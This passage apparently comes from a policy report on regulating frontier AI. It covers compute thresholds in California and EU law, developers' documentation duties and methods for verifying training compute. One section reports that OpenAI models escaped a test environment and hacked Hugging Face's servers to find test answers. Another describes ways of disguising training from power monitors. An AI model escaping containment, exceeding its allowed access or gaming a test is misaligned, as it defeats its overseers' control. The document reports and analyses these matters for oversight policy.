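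Sacks objects that a 10²⁵ threshold would cover developers of less capable systems, and that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers. This concern is serious because rules that only the leading laboratories can afford would protect them from competition.

At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the final run would cost $14 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up or a university consortium might reach that threshold by training a model from scratch, but a hobbyist would not come close. Fine-tuners are more exposed. If the law counts the base model's compute, a lower threshold would classify many more open models as frontier models and so cover the small companies that adapt them.

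AB 1 partly addresses this problem by reserving its strongest requirements for companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Smaller developers above 10²⁵ FLOP would still have some duties. Sacks's point therefore better supports keeping those duties light than keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher threshold would spare start-ups some paperwork, but that benefit is outweighed by its missing most of a leading company's current models.

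Even a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would miss a model like DeepSeek-V3. Lowering the threshold further would bring in many more ordinary models for each capable one. A power to designate particular models, like the EU's, seems a better way to cover capable models that fall below the threshold.

### What California's November 2026 review says about scope

Newsom's administration published recommendations on November 18, separately from the Department of Technology's annual review. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model to be shut down in an emergency, and cap recursive self-improvement,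 in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

"All AI companies" covers far more companies than SB 53 does, and the summary gives no compute, revenue or spending threshold to narrow it. Taken literally, it would include a two-person company selling a small chatbot, for which testing at every stage of training would make little sense. Mowshowitz says AB 1 implements the recommendations and sometimes goes further, but it covers only developers of frontier models.

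The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, but they may outlast Newsom's term as governor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to implement them.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the only service that connected it to the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for a legislative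 hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

People have given two reasons why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. One is that the law covers incidents involving frontier models, so it would not apply if both models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, so outsiders can't confirm that they were below this threshold.

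The other reason, for which the evidence is much stronger, is that the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The Assembly briefing lists the reportable harms as death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in was serious, but nobody has reported harm of that kind. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold". This threshold concerns harm rather than compute, so the definition would have excluded the incident even if both models were far above 10²⁶.

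SB 53's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Whether that exception applies here is arguable. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the test was designed to elicit hacking within a closed environment, and OpenAI had not asked the models to leave it. It is also an open question whether the models deceived OpenAI. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether the incident was reportable.

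The incident is therefore a poor argument for lowering the compute threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵ and the same definition, OpenAI still would not have had to report it. A wider definition would have required a report, provided the models counted as frontier models. AB 1 would add loss-of-control incidents like this one to the list and require reports within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would also lower the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from 50 to one.

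Despite the gap in the reporting law, California sued OpenAI on November 16 over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including this one, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026).

### Regulating a developer's spending or research compute

A spending test applies to the company instead of the model. AB 1's $100 million test would cover a laboratory with no revenue, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out of the stricter class. AB 1's test would exclude a company like Airbnb from that class unless it spent heavily on frontier research. The weakness of a spending test is that officials have to decide what counts as frontier research and development, and companies can label their spending in different ways.

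The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure filed with the state's Attorney General, lists several measures of size besides 10²⁶ FLOP: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 employees in AI work. It also has a separate requirement about frontier capability. Valuation and capital raised would help identify laboratories that have nothing to sell, but they reflect investors' expectations as much as what a company can build.

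SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day as AB 1, would go further by limiting how companies use their compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's two main mechanisms in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

The first is a cap on the percentage of a company's compute that goes to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a delay that starts when a developer last changes a frontier model's parameters. During the delay, the developer could sell access to the model, test it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Both rules would take effect on April 1, 2027. The bill does not yet set the percentage or the length of the delay.

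These limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter.

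Lifland and colleagues worry most about the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because the limits do not cover work on models below it. Only spending on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion, so the bill would not cover a company that spent $700 million on large models and $800 million on smaller ones. The delay does not apply to smaller models either, and Lifland and colleagues think that a new model just below the threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that a delay of several months would leave available for research.

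That seems possible but far from certain. If efficiency triples each year, six months of progress is equivalent to using 1.7 times as much compute. If it grows tenfold each year, the figure is 3.2 times. That would be enough to match a model trained with 2 or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but far too little to match one trained with 10²⁷. Distillation or a sudden speed-up in research could close more of the gap. How serious the loophole is depends on how much compute the leading models used, which the McCandlish and Sacks statements don't settle.

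Outsourcing is another gap. A start-up could do research with a large developer's newest model without any delay, and the start-up's compute would not count towards the large developer's cap. The results might then reach the large developer. Lifland and colleagues also object that each developer could measure its operations by whichever method gives the lowest share for research.

Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon approves of AB 1 but worries about setting its cap as a fraction of compute. Under a cap of this kind, a company whose total compute grew could do more research without exceeding the limit.

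Neither bill is close to becoming law. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the legislature has not yet considered SB 27, and that its session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. April 1 would be an unusually early start for such a complicated law.

### Federal bills and drafts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much they let the regulator decide.

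Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so its definition of "advanced" would determine who needs a licence. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and a mistake in its scope would burden companies less. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the only one of the three that would allow limits on technical inputs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. Those inputs could include compute, but the regulator would have to choose the measure and the level.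 Most of the provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft, would override state and local laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The act could therefore suspend parts of AB 1 and SB 27 even if California passed them. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the new Congress, which begins on January 3, 2027.

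## What must developers record and report?

European law can require a developer to announce a large model before training ends, keep a technical file on it, and publish a summary of its training data. The file covers compute, parameters and data, but officials see it only if they ask for it. The public sees much less. In the latest edition of the best-known index of developers' openness, only two of 13 companies disclosed the compute used for the final training run of their leading model.

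Suppose a company plans a model called Heron and expects pretraining to take 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but later stages will bring the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵.

### Notice before training ends

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show this. If the Commission learns of such a model some other way, it can designate the model as having systemic risk.

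The second trigger can come well before training ends. Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers plan training carefully and allocate compute in advance, so they can know whether a model will cross the threshold. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the Commission's AI Office has stressed the same point.

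Heron's deadline depends on when it plans the later stages. If it has already budgeted for them when it commits to pretraining, it knows then that the total will exceed 10²⁵, and the two weeks start from that commitment. If it decides halfway through pretraining to add a lot of reinforcement learning, the two weeks start from that decision.

The Act does not define when a developer "knows". In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues identify six points at which a developer becomes more certain.

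| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Most compute it could use; rough size of the model |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Approximate parameters and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture; better compute estimate |
| Commitment of resources for pretraining | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
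| Start of training | First day | Actual use of the chips |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute |

The study recommends requiring notice at the fourth point, when the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. This is inconsistent with its summary, which recommends a first notice three to four weeks before training. Under a two-week deadline, a company that commits its chips ten days before training could notify the Commission as late as four days into the run.

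The researchers want the notice to be detailed enough for officials to repeat the estimate. It would list the chips assigned to each stage, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely durations, and the assumptions behind the calculation. A developer has all of this information by the time it reserves the chips.

Officials can learn little about risk from early notice, since they have no model to test. The provider will also find it hard to argue for an exemption at that stage, except by comparing its model's design with existing models. Erben, Negele and colleagues therefore propose a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. They suggest requiring a developer that updates a model continuously to give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

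### The EU's technical file

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, except for some providers of open-source models without systemic risk. *Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". These include the design of the model and its training process, the computational resources used, the training time and the energy used.

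The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, offers a standard way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories do not have to use its *Model Documentation Form*. The form specifies whether the information in each field is for the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model.

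| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | Same range |
| Architecture | About 20 words | Same | Same |
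| Types of input and output | List | Same | Same |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Types of data source | Tick boxes | Same | Same |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | About 300 words | Same | Nothing |
| Cleaning and filtering of data | About 300 words | Same | Same |
| Training stages and methods | About 400 words | Same | Nothing |
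| Earlier model that this one modifies | Name and version | Same | Same |

Providers give downstream companies the part of the file meant for them without waiting for a request. If a downstream company asks for more information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits, a signatory must normally reply within 14 days. Officials receive only what they request. They must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what they strictly need. National authorities send their requests through the AI Office. Signatories keep the file up to date and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

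The form leaves out several facts described as useful in earlier sections. It has a field for total parameters but not active ones, so officials can't apply the compute formula to a mixture-of-experts model. It has a field for one compute figure, with no breakdown by stage and no error range. Providers should include any teacher model that wrote synthetic data when they describe how they obtained their data, but the form has no field for the compute used to train the teacher.

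The AI Office can request additional information to fill these gaps if officials know what to ask for. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2. The Office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

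### What developers have to publish

The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training content, whether or not they have signed the code. The AI Office's template divides data into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. For crawled pages, large companies list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from each. One purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so it gives more detail about websites than about, for example, reinforcement learning tasks.

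California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians and has no compute threshold. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the kinds of data, and the number of data points, which can be a general range. They must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material and whether they used synthetic data. A developer could comply without revealing how much biology or program code a model was trained on.

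SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The report does not have to include training compute, parameters or data, even though compute determines whether the law applies. Heron's training compute is well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so its developer would not have to publish this report, though it would still publish a data summary.

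### A proposed national registry

Under the EU's system, most of the information stays with the company until an official requests it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government hold a central database instead. Developers would register qualifying models before deployment and confirm or update their entries twice a year.

Each entry would cover:

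- the developer, the model's functions and whether it is open source
- the number of parameters and a general description of the architecture
- compute used in training, retraining and post-training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the hardware used and the security protecting the model
- evaluation methods and results, and monitoring after release.

McKernon and colleagues compare the proposed AI registry with registers that governments already keep for drugs, medical devices and nuclear materials. The EU, for instance, requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The AI registry would not involve a licence or set safety standards. A developer could register a family of models and maintain full information only for the most capable ones. Governments would fine developers that failed to register, and businesses using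 a frontier model would have to check that it was registered.

A registry makes it much easier to compare models and notice trends, because officials don't have to suspect something before they can look. It also puts many companies' secrets in one place, which makes a security breach more harmful. Registration before deployment would come too late to give notice of a training run, and would miss models that a company only uses internally. Regulators would therefore need to combine a registry with something like the EU's early notice.

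Neither the registry proposal nor the EU form has a field for how much AI systems contributed to a model's development. A framework from the advocacy group ARI would fill this gap, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### A specimen record

A more useful record for Heron would start with the compute used at each stage. The calculations use Heron's 60 billion active parameters, except for synthetic data generation, where they use the teacher model's 200 billion.

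| Stage | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 60 billion × 24 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.8–9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6 × 60 billion × 50 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.6–2.0 × 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 2 × 60 billion × 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.8–3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 6 × 60 billion × 5 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.4–2.3 × 10²⁴ |
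| Synthetic data from the teacher | 2 × 200 billion × 3 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.1–1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2–1.6 × 10²⁵ |

The rest of the record could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counting method | Architecture formula for the total; hardware logs give 9.5 × 10²⁴ for pretraining |
| Counting rule | EU cumulative count; excludes evaluations, discarded experiments and the teacher's training |
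| Parameters | 1.2 trillion in total, 60 billion active |
| Pretraining tokens by source | Web pages 15 trillion; code 4 trillion; books and papers 2 trillion; synthetic text 2 trillion; captioned images 1 trillion |
| Repetition | 16 trillion unique tokens, seen 1.5 times on average |
| Modalities | Text and images in; text out |
| Teacher | Heron Large, an unreleased model from the same company, trained with 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
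| Reinforcement learning tasks | 400,000: programming 45%, mathematics 35%, general 15%, cybersecurity 5% |

Pretraining accounts for only about 61% of Heron's total compute, so a record of pretraining alone would put Heron below the EU threshold, even though the low end of the range for the total is above it. Without the active parameter count, an official might apply the formula to all 1.2 trillion parameters and wrongly place Heron above California's threshold too.

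The entry for the teacher model is perhaps the most useful. The teacher took more than three times as much compute as Heron, which suggests that Heron may be more capable than its own compute total implies. The entry also reveals that the company has a larger model it hasn't released.

In the EU form, the AI Office would see a total of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.2 trillion parameters. National authorities would see "10²⁵" for compute and "more than 1 trillion" for parameters, and a downstream company would see only the parameter range.

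### How much do developers disclose?

The best long-running evidence on voluntary disclosure comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern how the company built its flagship model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

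| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour because the researchers also replaced more than half of the indicators, made others stricter, and scored several companies for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% to 30%.

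Companies disclosed the least about the information a regulator would need to track the drivers of capability. On average they earned 26% of the available points for compute and 15% for the properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 earned no points for data properties. Only IBM and Writer, which mainly serve businesses, disclosed the compute for the final training run. The models that probably used the most compute were among those with the least disclosure. Seven companies named the models that theirs depended on, such as a teacher model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model.

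Releasing a model's parameters does not solve this problem. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish parameters but scored below average. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined in August 2026 included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

These scores measure what companies tell the public, so a company with a low score may still have excellent internal records. The EU could not yet penalize companies for breaching its duties when the researchers did their scoring, and the researchers expect the mandatory data summaries to improve disclosure in later editions.

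### The case for confidentiality

Developers keep data records private for reasons including competition, legal risk and security. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. Compute records are sensitive too, because a rival could learn from how a company divides its compute.

IBM's score of 95, including every point for how it built its model, shows that much fuller disclosure is possible, but it is weaker evidence that frontier developers could do the same without much commercial harm. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it markets openness to business customers as a reason to choose its models. Disclosure is riskier and less rewarding for a company that has spent far more on a general chatbot.

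Security is sometimes a weaker reason for withholding information than it seems. Eight of the 13 companies gave enough detail about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

Tiered access addresses much of the concern about rivals. Under the EU form, one office receives exact figures and a larger group of authorities receives rounded ones, so a leak from a national authority would reveal less. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who receives the information to protect trade secrets and maintain adequate cybersecurity. In public documents under California's SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

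Secrecy also burdens other companies. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies Heron would become a provider of the modified model after using about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The form does not give downstream companies Heron's training compute, so a company that can't estimate it has to use the fallback of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and could take on legal duties sooner than necessary. Publishing Heron's total training compute to two significant figures would largely solve this without revealing how the developer divided its compute or chose its data.

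The dispute over data sources is harder to settle because copyright holders want the details that some developers least want to reveal. Keeping these records confidential can protect a developer from its rivals, but it doesn't help a writer find out whether a company used her books. Regulators have a stronger case for keeping records of hazardous biological data confidential, because the public has less need for the details and an attacker could gain more from them.

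## How can reported figures be checked?

Regulators can check training compute far better than they can check data or methods. Compute requires chips, electricity and money, which chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers record independently. But a developer can copy a dataset or change a training method without leaving any trace outside the company. Even for compute, regulators still mostly rely on figures that companies report themselves. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all done so and that none had an independent technical way to verify the figures.

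| Evidence | What it can confirm | Main source of error | Cost and readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs, checked by an auditor | Compute for each stage; data and methods in part | Missing or mislabelled work | Mostly staff time; companies could start now |
| Cloud companies' records | Chip-hours and type of chip | Chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere | Low, since the records exist; ready |
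| Meters built into chips | Operations performed | Tampering | Years of development |
| Sensors on power cables | Whether chips are training a model | False alarms; disguised work | Needs access to the site; experimental |
| Inspection of data centres | Number and type of chips | Shows only the day of the visit | A lot of labour; ready |
| Outside estimates | Rough compute of a run; total chips | Often a factor of two or more | Cheap; ready |

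### The developer's own logs

An auditor can first check whether the reported compute matches the time the chips were in use. The specimen record for Heron gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, which would take about 6 million H100 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. Records from the system that assigns jobs to chips should show roughly that many chip-hours over the dates when the developer saved intermediate versions of the model.

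The log of one training run doesn't show what the company's other chips were doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) therefore propose that AI companies log all the computing they do, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). The log is meant to let companies prove they have slowed their research, but it could also confirm how much compute they used for training. Each entry would give the type of chip, the GPU-hours, the time, and other details depending on the kind of work.

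| Type of work | Person or account | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
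| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model; tokens; transcript; the work it monitors |

Companies would not log transcripts for customers with an agreement that the company stores none of their data.

The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, estimate how many were idle, and use AI classifiers and staff to decide which work improved capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. The company would publish its shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

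The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it says do not improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the chance would fall to 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's description.

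Dean and Larsen say this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about research on compute outside the company and capability research under another label, both of which can happen without an outright lie. They estimate that stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% for capability research might really use 21%. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail", so the 6% is better read as a target than as a measured error rate.

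A log like this would probably be good enough to check a compute threshold before it was good enough to enforce a cap on research, such as the one in California's SB 27. The Commission accepts a 30% error in compute estimates, and an auditor can count the hours of a training run without judging its purpose. However, the proposed fields leave out utilisation, which an auditor needs to convert GPU-hours to FLOP. Adding it would take little extra work because developers already measure it to find out why a run is slow.

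### Cloud companies' records

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has to confirm both that the compute they can see was used as the company says and that the company has no other compute. The company's logs can't confirm the second point, because they may omit some chips.

Cloud companies can help check reported figures because they own the chips that many developers use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the compute capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. A few suppliers could therefore confirm most of what either company reports. They already record chip-hours, chip type, network traffic and power use for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari rates this source as ready to use. The records are much less useful for checking a company such as Google, which owns its data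 centres, because the cloud company and the developer are the same firm.

Cloud companies can also tell roughly what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used measurements such as power and memory traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but those customers were not trying to hide anything. A company that wanted to avoid regulation might divide its work into smaller pieces. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud companies could probably detect this. Detection would be harder if the work were spread over several cloud companies that did not share records.

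Under one proposal, each cloud company would verify its large customers' identities and keep a running total of their chip-hours. The company would receive an alert when a customer approached a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Biden's revoked executive order is a partial precedent, because it required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

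### Can the chips themselves keep count?

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. They would be a cheap way to check compute if the operator were honest, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the operator controls the software that reads them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to falsify the figures.

A secure meter would count operations inside a protected part of the chip. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, which would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Regulators would therefore probably not have reliable on-chip counts until the early 2030s.

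Checks on chips' locations could be available sooner. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. These checks could confirm that a company's declared chips are where it says they are, but they would not show what the chips were computing.

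Some chips can also sign a statement about the program they are running, and an outsider can verify that statement without seeing the program. The versions Ansari reviewed worked on one chip at a time, but a frontier training run uses many thousands.

### What can power use reveal?

Sensors on a power cable avoid the need to trust the operator's hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws power differently when it updates the model's parameters.

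The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training. A detector that had not seen the hardest-to-detect disguise caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, though an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. All the results come from a single chip. A regulator would also need someone on site to install and guard the sensors.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on recordings of permitted work. It detected all 188 episodes in which prohibited training was mixed with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That false alarm rate is good for one chip, but across a cluster of 10,000 chips it would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The monitor also works only if the recordings are honest, so inspectors would have to supervise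 the recording.

A single meter for the whole data centre would be more practical. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm in 1% of recordings. That would be about three a day, so officials would want to combine readings over a longer period. With a full day of data, the detector caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers found, and only one honest run in 1,000 triggered a false alarm. In small experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same loss. However, the researchers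 simulated the power data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could also trigger the detector.

Detecting training is easier than measuring it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, asks how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could miss. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values the chip multiplies. A given amount of energy could therefore come from the declared work alone, or from a cheaper version of it plus something else. The most that an operator could hide is:

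hidden operations = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The chips' spare capacity sets a second limit on hidden work, and the smaller of the two limits applies. Based on measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared machine's computing capacity. The ratio can exceed one because the hidden work might use a number format that the chip processes faster. The worst case fell to 0.059 times the declared capacity under the assumption that inspectors could also rerun the declared work and observe the chips' settings.

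For a cluster that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at peak speed, a power meter alone could miss another 1.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the meter alone is useless for enforcing a threshold. With the strictest extra checks, it could miss at most 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Power readings are therefore worth collecting mainly alongside logs that an auditor can test.

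### Monitoring a model in use

Companies that sell access to a model count the tokens each customer uses for billing. Anyone who knows how many active parameters the model has can estimate most of the inference compute from that count. Customers' bills provide an independent check on the count, but nobody has such records for a downloaded model that runs on someone's own computer.

In a September 2026 study, Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Fifteen relied on technology that a major provider already used commercially, but this shows only that the technology exists, not that it would work well enough for a regulator. The methods counted as ready only when the company running the model cooperated and its users had limited skills. None of the 20 was adequate against a government running the model itself, and fine-tuning could remove safeguards built into the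 model.

The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second person rated seven of the methods and agreed on five, differing by one step on the other two. Checking individual requests also reduces privacy because, unlike checking a training run, it exposes what people ask a model. For capability monitoring, totals by model and the amount of compute per task would usually be enough.

### How well can outsiders estimate an undisclosed run?

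Epoch AI often has to work without the developer's help. Its *Estimation* page explains that papers often do not report compute, parameters or dataset size in a usable form, so staff estimate them. When a company has revealed something about its chips, Epoch AI can use the hardware method, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining. It runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and recording the spread of results. A 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results.

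Suppose news reports indicate a company trained a model on 20,000 H800 chips for 90 days. The range of utilisation alone gives an estimate of 2.3 to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the number of chips and the training time could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the estimate could be as low as 1.0 × 10²⁵ or as high as 1.2 × 10²⁶. All three inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so the 90% interval is roughly 2 to 7 × 10²⁵. An official could be fairly sure that this model was above the EU threshold and below California's, but could not tell whether a reported figure of 3 × 10²⁵ should have been 6 × 10²⁵.

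According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence ratings in its database now depend on these 90% intervals. Regulators should use the intervals as well as the central estimates, and consider which models are missing from the database. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented or to meet its standard for a notable model.

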